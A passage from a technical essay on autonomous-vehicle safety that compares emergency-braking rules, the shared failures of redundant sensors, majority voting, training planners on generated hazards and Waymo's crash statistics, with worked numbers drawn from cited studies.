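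For now, cars built from September 2029 must comply with the automatic emergency braking standard, FMVSS 127. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the date to September 2031 and asked for data on false alarms and the risks of unexpected braking (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Despite the title, the extension is not yet final. An industry lawsuit against the standard has been on hold since February 2025 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The head of the group that sued warns that, without substantial changes, cars will drive erratically and frustrate their owners (Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*). NHTSA, however, has estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year.

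### Trading misses for false alarms

In simulations, an emergency-braking rule designed to catch nearly every collision can also produce many false alarms. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes such a rule for an end-to-end planner. The first version triggered at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions, but it also triggered in 29 of 46 runs in which nothing went wrong. Most of the false alarms came from cars parked at the kerb. The camera software draws a rectangle around each car, and from an oblique angle the corners of that rectangle extend beyond the wheels and into the planned path.

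The planner was built for a competition that did not penalise a car for being hit from behind and gave full marks for progress once the car had covered 80 per cent of the expected distance. Tuning a planner to such a score will make it brake too often, because the score leaves out most of the harm done by unnecessary braking.

A stricter trigger gives the opposite result. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a last-resort brake that engages only after several consecutive scans confirm a danger. In simulated crossings, it braked in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions (76 per cent) and in 1.1 per cent of harmless cases, or about one in 89. If real crossings were like the simulated ones, a car in a busy city could still make a needless emergency stop every day.

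The clearest comparison of different rules on the same data comes from robots among pedestrians, not from cars. Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, took recordings of people walking through public places and placed imaginary stationary robots among them. A robot was supposed to stop whenever someone came within half a metre. The researchers tried three rules:

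- The strict rule measures only how far to the left or right of the robot a person appears in the camera image, so it also stops the robot for people far in front of or behind it.
- The looser rule uses the estimated distance along the ground.
- The margin rule uses the same distance but first subtracts twice the typical error in the person's position.

| Rule | Zara01: time stopped unnecessarily | Zara01: dangers missed | Hotel: time stopped unnecessarily | Hotel: dangers missed |
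|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20.6% | 13.0% | 14.6% | 51.2% |
| Looser | 1.1% | 40.6% | 1.1% | 71.4% |
| Uncertainty margin | 11.7% | 15.1% | 14.0% | 46.7% |

In Zara01, one of the two recordings, switching from the looser rule to the margin rule adds 10.6 percentage points of unnecessary stopping and removes 25.5 points of missed dangers. Switching from the margin rule to the strict rule adds another 8.9 points of stopping but removes only 2.1 points of misses, so each extra point of stopping prevents about a tenth as many misses as in the first switch. In the other recording, Hotel, the strict rule causes more unnecessary stopping and misses more dangers than the margin rule.

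Even with exact positions, the strict rule kept the robots in Zara01 stopped unnecessarily for about a quarter of the time. It missed no necessary stops in that test, because a person can never be closer than their sideways distance. Better sensors would not have removed the unnecessary stops, because the rule uses only sideways distance.

The margin rule depends on a good position estimate. When Taiwo and Ekechi estimated positions with a cruder method, with typical errors of 1.4 to 1.7 m instead of 0.5 to 0.6 m, the margin produced 2.4 to 3.3 times as many unnecessary stops as the strict rule. The camera software also detected only 43 per cent of people in Zara01 and 26 per cent in Hotel, and no margin could help with those it missed.

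The pattern of diminishing returns probably applies to cars too, because the last few misses that a wider margin prevents are the hardest to tell apart from harmless situations. The exact percentages will not apply, because the robots never moved, nobody was driving behind them, and the cameras were overhead.

### Planners that stop for harmless objects

Some false alarms happen even when the perception software makes no mistake. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) presents PlanFuzz, a testing tool that searches for scenes in which a planner fails to proceed although normal driving rules would allow it to. The tool found nine flaws in three planners from Apollo and Autoware, with at least one in each. Seven could leave the car stopped permanently, another could keep it from reaching its destination, and the last could cause an emergency stop.

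The triggers included cardboard boxes and parked bicycles that were entirely off the road. In one simulation, parked bicycles kept the car waiting at an empty junction. The researchers also recorded sensor data from a real car with a human driver and fed it to Autoware. The software detected the roadside objects correctly but still returned a stop decision in every frame.

One of the nine flaws was probably a programming mistake. Wan and colleagues trace the other eight to overcautious settings or logic, such as too wide a buffer around roadside objects or a wrong guess about what a road user intends. These eight are a problem for supporters of fixed margins, because the planners were following their rules correctly. Anyone who knows how a planner reacts to a harmless object could also use one to block a road on purpose, so a low rate of needless stops in ordinary driving is only partly reassuring.

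The study covers open-source software from 2022, and companies' own planners may not share these flaws. PlanFuzz can find flaws but cannot prove that none remain. Reducing the buffers at all speeds might cause collisions, so Wan and colleagues suggest margins that shrink at lower speeds. This makes sense for a car squeezing past a box, because at 5 m/s it can stop in about 4 m, assuming the same delay and braking as before, and any contact would do less damage.

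### Slowing early

Easing off had the lowest expected cost in the earlier mattress calculation, and it also makes a later stop gentler. Suppose the software detects something in the lane 80 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s but cannot yet tell whether it is a mattress or flattened cardboard. After 0.5 s, the car starts to slow at 2 m/s². Once the software has identified the object, the car is assumed to hold its speed for another 0.5 s before responding.

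| Distance at which the software identifies the object | Speed after early slowing | Braking then needed to stop | Braking needed if the car had stayed at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 17.9 m/s | 3.9 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² |
| 40 m | 16.7 m/s | 4.4 m/s² | 6.7 m/s² |
| 30 m | 15.5 m/s | 5.4 m/s² | 10.0 m/s² |

If the object turns out to be a mattress and the software identifies it at 30 m, the car that slowed early can stop with firm but ordinary braking, while the car that stays at 20 m/s needs all the grip a dry road can provide. Slowing early also gives the software more time to decide. If braking is limited to 7 m/s², the software in the car that stays at 20 m/s must decide 39 m from the object, about 2.1 s after detecting it. In the car that slows early, it can wait until the object is 22 m away, 3.3 s after detection.

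If the object turns out to be cardboard, a car that identifies it at 40 m and then speeds up at 2 m/s² loses only about a third of a second. If it slowed like this 50 times an hour, it would lose less than 20 seconds. In the earlier example, a car following 20 m behind would still have had 16.9 m of room. A full stop at 7 m/s² would lose more than six seconds, even if the car set off again at once.

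A wide safety margin causes more false alarms than a narrow one, but each can be milder because the car starts to respond further away. A narrow margin leaves room only for hard braking. Much of the disagreement about false alarms disappears if the car slows gently when an object enters the wide margin and brakes hard only when the object is close and still in the car's path.

The approach depends on detecting the object early, which may be impossible for a chain or for debris behind a crest. A car that slows for everything will also drive passively, as SafetyNet's car did more often with its fallback, and human drivers have learned to take advantage of timid robotaxis.

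### Braking in proportion, moving over and asking for help

Slowing early works only if the braking increases as the car gets closer. A simple rule is to apply at least the deceleration needed to stop in the remaining distance, which is 2.9 m/s² at the start of the example above. A car that follows this rule from the first moment never has to brake harder than that, and it can release the brakes as soon as the software recognises the object as harmless.

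Recent tests of Autoware show that gentle braking can fail to prevent a collision if it does not increase when needed. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes one group of 102 collisions. The car reacted within 1.5 s in 82 of them, but in most cases it braked at 0.5 m/s² or less, regardless of how much braking it needed. At 0.5 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 400 m to stop.

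Moving over within the lane avoids the risk of being hit from behind, but it works only for objects near the edge, not for a mattress in the middle. A car 2.1 m wide in the centre of a 3.6 m lane has 0.75 m on each side. If a box sticks half a metre into the lane, the car would pass it with 0.25 m of clearance, or 0.75 m after shifting half a metre away, though the shift brings it closer to traffic on the other side. In the same assessment of Autoware, a stopped vehicle partly blocked the lane in 252 runs. The car drove past without stopping in 84 of them and never touched the vehicle, but its smallest clearance was 0.24 m, which would be far too little if someone opened a door.

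Asking a remote operator is useful mainly once the car has almost stopped, since a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 80 m in four seconds. The operator can then identify a box that the software cannot. But Wan and colleagues describe a video of a Waymo robotaxi that got stuck beside traffic cones that were not blocking its way. Asking for remote help twice made matters worse, and other drivers had to use the opposite lane to get past. The trip took more than ten minutes longer than it should have, and Waymo had to send a roadside team.

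## Whether planner and checker fail together

Suppose a planner proposes a path through an obstacle once in 1,000 hours, and its checker wrongly approves 1 in 100 of all dangerous paths. If the two fail independently, a dangerous path gets through about once in 100,000 hours. But the checker receives only the dangerous paths that the planner failed to avoid, which are not a random sample. If the objects that fool the planner also fool the checker, the checker may approve nearly all of those paths, and the car is hardly safer than it would be without one. For example, a checker that relied on Waymo's damage score would also have been fooled by the utility pole and approved the path into it.

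Sensor systems that back each other up have the same problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues express the amount of shared failure as a single number, *c*, so we can calculate how much a design can tolerate.

### The bound for three sensor systems

In their design, three systems each decide whether the current situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. In an hour of driving, each system has a probability of at most *p* of a miss and at most *p* of a false alarm. Any two systems make the same kind of error together at most *c* times as often as they would if they were independent. For systems A and B:

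P(A and B both miss) ≤ c × P(A misses) × P(B misses) ≤ cp²

The majority misses a danger when at least two systems miss it. There are three possible pairs, so adding up their joint probabilities covers every such case:

P(majority misses) ≤ 3cp²

This sum triple-counts the case in which all three miss, so it can overstate the risk but never understate it. The same steps give a bound of 3cp² for false alarms, so the probability of a wrong vote of either kind is at most 6cp².

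Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want this probability to be no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour. The table shows the bound for systems that each make either error at most once in 100,000 hours (*p* = 10⁻⁵).

| c | 6cp² | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.6 times |
| 1.67 | 10⁻⁹ | equal |
| 1,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 600 times |
| 100,000 (fully shared blind spot) | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 times |

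The design misses the target if *c* exceeds 1.67, so it can tolerate very few shared errors. If *c* were 1,000, each system would have to be about 25 times as reliable to meet the target.

The last row is the worst case. Two systems cannot both miss more often than one of them does, so the probability that both miss is at most *p*, and *c* is at most 1/*p*. At that limit, 6cp² becomes 6*p*, and the benefit of squaring *p* disappears. All three systems then miss the same dangers, and the car misses them as often as it would with one system.

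### Why Mobileye expects few shared errors

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect *c* to be small because different sensors have different weaknesses. Radar works well in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while cameras struggle in bad weather but have no trouble with metal. In fog, heavy rain and snow, cameras tend to miss objects, while lidar tends to detect objects that are not there because airborne particles reflect its light. The calculation treats misses and false alarms separately, so these two errors do not count as a shared failure.

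This argument is reasonable for ordinary objects in ordinary weather, but it is weaker for a mattress in fog, because the camera may miss the mattress and false lidar returns may hide it.

They also argue that two systems are unlikely to cause a dangerous false alarm together in fog, because the lidar system would already have slowed the car, and an emergency stop at low speed does little harm. But that seems to require letting one system slow the car on its own, which a strict majority rule would not allow.

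Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy™* (2020) describes how the company develops its camera-only system apart from its radar-lidar system to keep their errors separate. Each system builds its own description of the road and applies the RSS rules to it, and Mobileye tested each on a separate fleet of cars. Many developers instead combine all the sensors into one description, which lets the sensors complement each other but leaves the car with a single description that can be wrong. Mobileye expects separation to cut the driving data needed for validation from millions of hours to tens of thousands.

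Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz give another reason to train the systems separately. They analyse a simplified task in which radar and lidar are easy to learn from and cameras are hard. If each sensor system fails once in 1,000 hours, independently of the others, separate training and a majority vote reduce the error rate to the order of one in a million. A single network trained on all the sensors soon learns to use radar and lidar, but then stays at roughly one error in 1,000 for a very long time, because it makes too few errors for training to teach it much about using the cameras. The analysis assumes independent failures, so it cannot show that real sensors fail independently.

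### How separate systems come to share errors

Systems that use different sensors can still share errors that come from training data, labels, maps or calibration. If no training set contains a mattress, a camera network and a lidar network may both treat one as background. Werling and colleagues describe training the radar, lidar and camera networks on separately collected data to reduce this risk, and checking the training tools for errors. But two fleets that drive for the same number of hours on similar roads will both encounter few mattresses.

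Labels can also carry errors from one system to another. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe software that labels recordings automatically, using a powerful lidar and data from later in the recording. They also describe a large "teacher" network that trains smaller networks for different products. If the labelling software leaves out low debris, every network trained on its labels can learn to ignore low debris. It is unclear from the presentation whether Mobileye's camera and radar-lidar systems share a teacher.

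The map is a weak third check for a similar reason. The 2017 design by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues has three main components: cameras, a detailed map, and radar with lidar. The map is built from other cars' camera data, and the software uses it to place objects from the camera images in three dimensions, so a map error can put a correctly detected object in the wrong place. A mattress that fell off a truck a minute ago will not be on the map, which leaves only two systems to detect it unless the design counts radar and lidar separately.

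Calibration errors are harder to notice. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that a calibration fault can shift the positions of objects while every sensor appears healthy. Software faults can also freeze or delay data before the system combines it. A checker that receives the same delayed data as the planner will place a moving object in the same wrong position.

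Some objects are hard for every sensor to detect. Werling and colleagues point out that radar and lidar software can both struggle to separate a stationary object from the background, and a mattress would be one such object. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* and *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) therefore point to much the same test of a design. A developer should ask which failures each sensor covers, and in which areas around the car, instead of counting sensors.

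A few difficult hours are enough to make *c* very large. Suppose conditions are unusually difficult in 1 hour out of 10,000, and each system has a 10 per cent chance of missing a danger in such an hour and no chance in any other. Each system's overall miss rate is then 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the two systems fail independently of each other within the difficult hours, they miss together at a rate of 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 × 0.1, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. Independence across all hours would give 10⁻¹⁰, so *c* is 10,000.

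Werling and colleagues deal with this by estimating each sensor's performance separately for each kind of situation, such as a stationary vehicle partly blocking the lane. They also model shared causes such as rain, which reduces the sensors' detection range and increases the car's stopping distance. This is better than assuming that *c* is small, but it covers only the situations that someone has listed.

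### What researchers have measured

The most relevant measurement is in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same recorded street scenes and noted which of the 187,544 labelled objects each detector found. The last two columns of the table are derived from their figures.

| Distance from the car | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | c |
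|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 1.8 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 1.5 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 1.3 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 1.2 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 1.5 |

The sensors complement each other. The camera alone found 16.8 per cent of traffic cones but only 2.9 per cent of trucks. The low values of *c* provide only limited reassurance, because *c* can reach the thousands only in systems that rarely fail. When the camera misses 77 per cent of distant objects, *c* cannot exceed 1.3, however closely the errors match.

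Correlation gives a different impression of the same data. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, show that two systems with a small error rate *p* and a correlation of ρ (rho) fail together with a probability of about ρp + p². Dividing by *p*² gives

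c ≈ 1 + ρ/p

At an error rate of 10⁻⁵, a correlation of just 0.01 between planner and checker failures makes *c* about 1,000, so even a slight tendency to fail together can produce a value that seems extreme.

In the data from Cao and colleagues, the correlation between the two detectors' misses is about 0.16 for objects within 10 m. If better systems kept *c* at 1.8, the bound at *p* = 10⁻⁵ would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, which would almost meet the target. If they kept the correlation at 0.16, *c* would be about 16,000 and the bound about 10⁻⁵, nearly 10,000 times the target. The case for independence depends heavily on whether *c* or the correlation stays the same as detectors improve, which the data do not show.

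These figures also cover failures to detect a single object at a single moment, whereas a car's sensors scan an obstacle many times as the car approaches it. The figures leave out radar and false alarms.

Separately trained networks share many more errors when they use the same kind of input than when they use different kinds. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters or small photographs. The correlation between their errors was 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks learned from the same images and 0.57 to 0.66 when they learned from different ones. Changing the network's design made almost no difference. When the researchers gave each network a view of the same digit from a different angle, as a crude stand-in for different sensors, the correlation fell to about 0.25. Training the networks to disagree reduced it further, but only by making some of them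 much less accurate.

Network design mattered more in a recent simulated driving test. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, found that two closely related camera detectors both erred on 14.5 per cent of objects, compared with 7.1 per cent for the least similar pair. Even five different detectors all erred on 4.4 per cent of objects, and no voting rule can correct errors that every detector makes.

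None of these measurements covers rare obstacles such as mattresses. Cao and colleagues say their data contain too few examples of rare categories to support conclusions, and the other two studies did not test unfamiliar debris with real sensors.

Showing that *c* is small in ordinary driving also takes a great deal of data. If *p* is 10⁻⁵ and *c* is 1,000, the two systems will miss a danger together about once in 10 million hours, so 100,000 hours of test data would almost certainly contain no joint miss. Ruling out that value of *c* with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 million hours without a joint miss. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that proving a low enough correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. This weakens Mobileye's case for testing with less data, because a small data set can show that each system is reliable but not that the systems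 fail separately.

Tests with unusual objects would take much less time, because the systems should fail at them more often. Suppose a developer places odd objects on a test track 200 times and each of two systems misses 20 per cent of them. Both systems would miss the same object about eight times if their failures were independent, and 40 times if they always failed on the same objects. A few days of testing could distinguish these cases, but only for the kinds of object the developer thought to include.

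### Majority vote or single veto

With a majority vote, two systems that miss an obstacle can overrule the one that detected it. The alternative is to let any one system trigger braking. If the systems fail independently, this rule misses a danger only when all three do, with probability *p*³, but it brakes needlessly whenever any of them raises a false alarm, with probability about 3*p*. A majority vote makes each kind of error with probability about 3*p*². The table again uses 10⁻⁵ for *p*.

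| Rule for braking | Miss, per hour | False alarm, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One system alone | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Any one of three | 10⁻¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| At least two of three | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| All three | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵ |

The majority vote is the only rule that greatly reduces both errors, which is why BMW uses a version of it. To make the difference easier to see, suppose the systems are less reliable, each making each type of error once in 1,000 hours, and a fleet of 1,000 cars drives 10 hours a day. If any one system can demand braking, the fleet makes about 30 needless stops a day and misses one danger in nearly three centuries. With a majority vote, it makes about one needless stop a month and misses about one danger a month.

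A car with only two systems cannot settle a disagreement by majority vote. If either system can trigger braking, as in the neuro-symbolic guard, misses are rare but false alarms double. If both must agree before the car brakes, false alarms are rare but misses double.

The case for a majority vote is much weaker for unrecognised obstacles, because each system may miss them often. Suppose three independent systems each miss 30 per cent of mattresses. A majority vote still misses 21.6 per cent, while a rule that lets any one system veto the plan misses 2.7 per cent. If each system misses 60 per cent, the majority vote misses 64.8 per cent, which is worse than using one system alone. For example, the lidar might detect a mattress while the camera software fails to recognise it and the radar gets only a weak reflection from the foam. The vote would then discard the lidar's correct answer.

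A compromise is to let any one system slow the car gently but require two to agree before the car brakes hard. If only one system ever detects a mattress in the road, the car still hits it, though at a lower speed, unless that system alone is eventually allowed to stop the car.

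## Whether training teaches planners to avoid unfamiliar objects

Margins, checkers and votes matter less if the learned planner stops making the mistakes they are meant to catch. If training on more scenes, including rarer ones, can achieve that, developers can relax a fixed margin as planners improve. But they have to keep it if training corrects only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to include.

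Rare scenes take a long time to collect. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) is a public set of 4,021 driving segments, about 12 hours in total, showing situations that make up less than 0.03 per cent of driving. At that rate, a fleet has to record at least 40,000 hours of driving to capture 12 hours of them. Researchers therefore often create rare scenes to test and train planners.

### Hazards edited into ordinary streets

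In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) edited hazards into 850 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded street driving. They defined 21 types of hazard, such as a hidden pedestrian stepping out or a collapsed road surface. For each scene and hazard, they used a vision-language model to check whether the hazard would fit, choose a place for it and write instructions for an image editor. The editor changed that part of the camera images and left the road, light, weather and other traffic as they were. After an automated quality check, 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes remained. People inspected 168 of the edited scenes and accepted 163.

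The recorded driver's path may run straight through the new hazard, so it can no longer serve as the right answer. Luo and colleagues instead marked an area that the car must keep out of, set a required clearance around it and calculated four measures from each planner's path:

- The unsafe rate is the share of paths on which any part of the car enters the marked area.
- Clearance compliance is zero if the car enters the area. Otherwise it is the actual clearance divided by the required one, up to a maximum of 1. If the car must keep 1 m away and passes at 0.5 m, it scores 0.5.
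- Proximity response is highest when the clearance is exactly the required amount. With the same 1 m requirement, passing at 0.5 m scores 0.67 and passing at 2 m scores 0.5, so a high value does not mean that the path is safe.
- Path shift is the average distance between the paths planned for the original and the edited scene.

| Planner | Clearance compliance | Unsafe rate | Proximity response | Path shift |
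|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 21.03% | 78.11% | 18.59% | 1.57 m |
| Impromptu VLA | 19.64% | 78.92% | 18.87% | 2.20 m |
| LightEMMA | 18.66% | 79.51% | 18.04% | 1.68 m |
| VAD | 13.89% | 80.26% | 13.47% | 1.68 m |
| AutoVLA | 10.37% | 81.93% | 11.26% | 1.97 m |
| OmniDrive | 9.52% | 83.36% | 9.84% | 1.40 m |
| DrivoR | 4.86% | 92.13% | 5.42% | 1.25 m |

Even the best planner, ST-P3, entered the marked area in nearly four out of five scenes. Its compliance of 21.03 per cent is an average that includes partial credit, but when it stayed out of the area, it kept nearly all of the required clearance. DrivoR stayed out in only 7.87 per cent of scenes, and in those it kept about 60 per cent of the required clearance on average.

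A changed path was not always safer. Impromptu VLA changed its path the most but scored slightly worse than ST-P3. AutoVLA also changed its path more than ST-P3 did but scored half as well. Some planners clearly responded to the edit but moved the wrong way or not far enough.

ST-P3, from 2022, is the oldest of the seven planners, and DrivoR is among the newest. The four planners that build on vision-language models did not beat ST-P3 either. Seven planners are too few, and their training data too different, to establish a trend, but these results give no sign that newer training methods have solved the problem.

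The test is open-loop, so each planner plans once from a recorded moment and cannot correct its path as the car approaches the object. A real car replans many times a second, so some of these paths might have ended in a late stop. The edits change only camera images, so the test cannot show what a car with lidar would do. It also includes no deployed commercial system.

Planners may also respond differently to an edited image than to a real hazard, even when the edit looks real to a person. Judging by the manual check, about 3 per cent of the edits are visibly faulty, far too few to explain unsafe rates near 80 per cent. A more serious problem is that the main results do not show how often the paths planned for the original scenes would have crossed the same areas. Without that baseline, we cannot tell how much danger the planners removed by changing their paths.

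### The same road with a different obstacle

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) provides such a baseline. Like the test of the neuro-symbolic guard, it uses 100 pairs of short simulated routes, with one familiar and one unfamiliar route in each pair. The unfamiliar route might have a new kind of obstacle, an animal in place of a pedestrian, or a completely blocked road. The tests are closed-loop, meaning that each planner's actions change what its sensors record next.

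The success rates of seven learned planners were on average 22.8 per cent lower, in relative terms, on unfamiliar routes than on familiar ones. The rate for TransFuser++, the only planner with lidar, fell from 78.5 to 61.1 per cent, which was still the highest of the seven on unfamiliar routes.

When the right response was to brake for an unfamiliar animal, vehicle or sign, the four strongest planners did fairly well, and their combined score for driving quality and success fell by only 7.2 per cent. They scored between 11 and 23 out of 100 when they had to steer round an unfamiliar obstacle in the lane. All four planners' scores fell from around 100 to zero when a wall, usually printed with a photograph of a road, blocked the way.

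Poor detection explains only some of these failures. PlanT 2.0 received the exact position of every object from the simulator, yet its score at roadworks fell from 100 to zero when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. It had apparently learned to change lanes when there were cones, rather than to avoid occupied space. TransFuser++ hit obstacles that were clearly visible in its lidar data but that its perception stage had not marked as objects. A checker that read the lidar directly could have detected these obstacles.

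A rule-based planner given exact positions completed 95.3 per cent of the unfamiliar routes, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover these scenarios. Its score therefore shows that the routes can be completed, not that rules generalise better than training. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) found that no type of planner, learned or rule-based, consistently avoided obstacles in simulation. In *Dash2Sim* (2026), which used roadworks reconstructed from dashcam videos, a learned planner with a rule-based safety mechanism scored highest. The paper describes a purely rule-based planner as safe but very conservative.

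The planners in *Fail2Drive* had trained on a small range of simulated obstacles, while a company's fleet records far more variety. The results are therefore good evidence of how planners behave when an object is outside their training data, but not of how often a commercial robotaxi encounters such an object.

### Training on generated dangers

If the training data was too narrow, adding the missing scenes should help. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*. They used two planners in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that reconstructs recorded streets and puts another vehicle in the car's way or on a collision course with it. They first found that the crashes were mainly planning failures, because in about 96 per cent of them the planner had detected the other vehicle in at least half of the relevant observations.

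They then made a fast copy of each planner's planning stage that takes object positions instead of video. They used it to search for movements of another vehicle that would endanger the car, and tried to calculate a safe escape from each. They discarded the 15 per cent of movements that left no escape. For each planner, they generated realistic video of 50 scenes and retrained the planning stage on these and ordinary driving, with the escapes as the right answers. They compared the results with those from three other ways of making 50 scenes.

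| Scenes added to training | SparseDrive: collision rate | DiffusionDrive: collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Car recovers from a disturbed path | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Vehicles that pass close by, not aimed at any planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks aimed at the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks aimed at this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

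Training on fifty well-chosen scenes roughly halved the collision rate and largely preserved ordinary driving, which is strong support for this approach. But the benefit was partly specific to each planner. DiffusionDrive gained only about a third as much from scenes chosen for SparseDrive as from scenes chosen for it, so a developer may have to search for weaknesses again whenever it changes the planner.

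*CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) reports more uneven results in the same simulator. After training on 100 generated scenes, SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7 to 28.2 per cent, and its rate for stationary vehicles fell from 56.3 to 19.7 per cent. UniAD's overall rate fell only from 66.7 to 65.2 per cent. Yet on new generated scenes, the error in UniAD's planned position three seconds ahead fell from 16.8 m to 2.0 m. A planner can evidently learn to reproduce the right path in an open-loop test without driving much more safely.

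SparseDrive's starting rate was almost twice as high in this study as in the one by Seyam and colleagues, so the absolute rates depend heavily on the test setup. Theocharous and colleagues also kept the version of SparseDrive that did best in closed-loop tests, which may make the improvement look larger than it would be on new scenes.

Neither study trained on debris or tested whether practice with vehicles helps a planner avoid a mattress. Both used vehicles as the only threats.

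Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Engine*, make perhaps the boldest case for this kind of training. They reconstruct risky events from driving logs, create variations of them and train the planner further on these variations. They report a 45.5 per cent lower collision rate in an industrial simulator and about 200 km of road testing in which nobody had to take over. However, Theocharous and colleagues point out that the method starts from events already in the logs, so it may not help with an object that no car has recorded.

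Such objects are difficult to generate. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a video generator that works from a map with a box for each road user. When the developers added an unusual object to the first frame, the video often became inconsistent because the map had no box for it. They then adapted the generator to keep such objects in the scene without a box, which lets them test planners on uncommon animals and oversized objects. Before this change, the simulator depended on a list of known objects, much as a modular planner does.

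### Planners that reason in words

The broad training of vision-language models could also help planners handle unfamiliar objects. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a planner that writes out its reasoning before it produces a path. Its planning was up to 12 per cent more accurate on hard cases than that of a version that produced only a path. In closed-loop simulation, it also left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters.

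A later test on real recordings supports part of this. For *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 uncommon scenes, including accidents, road closures and bad weather. They scored planned paths from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert. A reasonable path that ignored the route instruction could score at most 4. Alpamayo 2, a newer NVIDIA reasoning model, had the highest average, 5.06. UniAD, which does not reason in words, averaged 3.29, but this was still higher than the 3.13 for AutoVLA, another reasoning model.

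The models' reasoning was often better than their planned driving. For example, a model's reasoning might include that the lane ahead was partly closed and that the car should slow down and steer left, but its plan would be to continue straight at the same speed. Even the most consistent of the ten reasoning models failed to carry out at least one of its stated actions in about half of the scenes. For eight of the ten, following the stated actions would have given a better average score. These models therefore have some useful knowledge about rare scenes that they don't use when planning how to steer and brake.

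Luo and colleagues also tested whether a written reminder helps a vision-language model choose among five responses, such as slowing down or stopping. Without the reminder, the model chose an acceptable response 51.86 per cent of the time. A second model then examined the same images with a list of hazard types and wrote down the hazard it found and how to respond. With this reminder, the first model's accuracy rose to 70.71 per cent, and the share of responses that were not cautious enough fell from 45.53 to 29.18 per cent. This large gain required no retraining, but the list covered every type of hazard in the test.

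### Waymo's crash record

None of these tests covers Waymo's current driving software, and Waymo's record on public roads is much better than you might expect from them. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares the number of crashes they had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

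| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99.7% |

Waymo shows its confidence intervals as bars on a chart. The intervals in the table are recalculated from the crash counts, assuming the human rate is exact. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

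The human figures come from police reports and state mileage data. Waymo adjusts them for where its cars drive within each city and, for crashes with any injury, adds an estimate of unreported crashes. Its own counts include every crash of the given type, whoever was at fault. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier, peer-reviewed version of the comparison that covers the first 56.7 million miles.

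The comparison leaves out freeways, where a car would hit debris at higher speed. It also combines many software versions, and Waymo has not yet driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths alone.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, made its own comparison using about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. According to the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. Reportable crashes were only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and they were 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge which of Waymo's minor crashes a person would have reported, so the result depends partly on those judgements.

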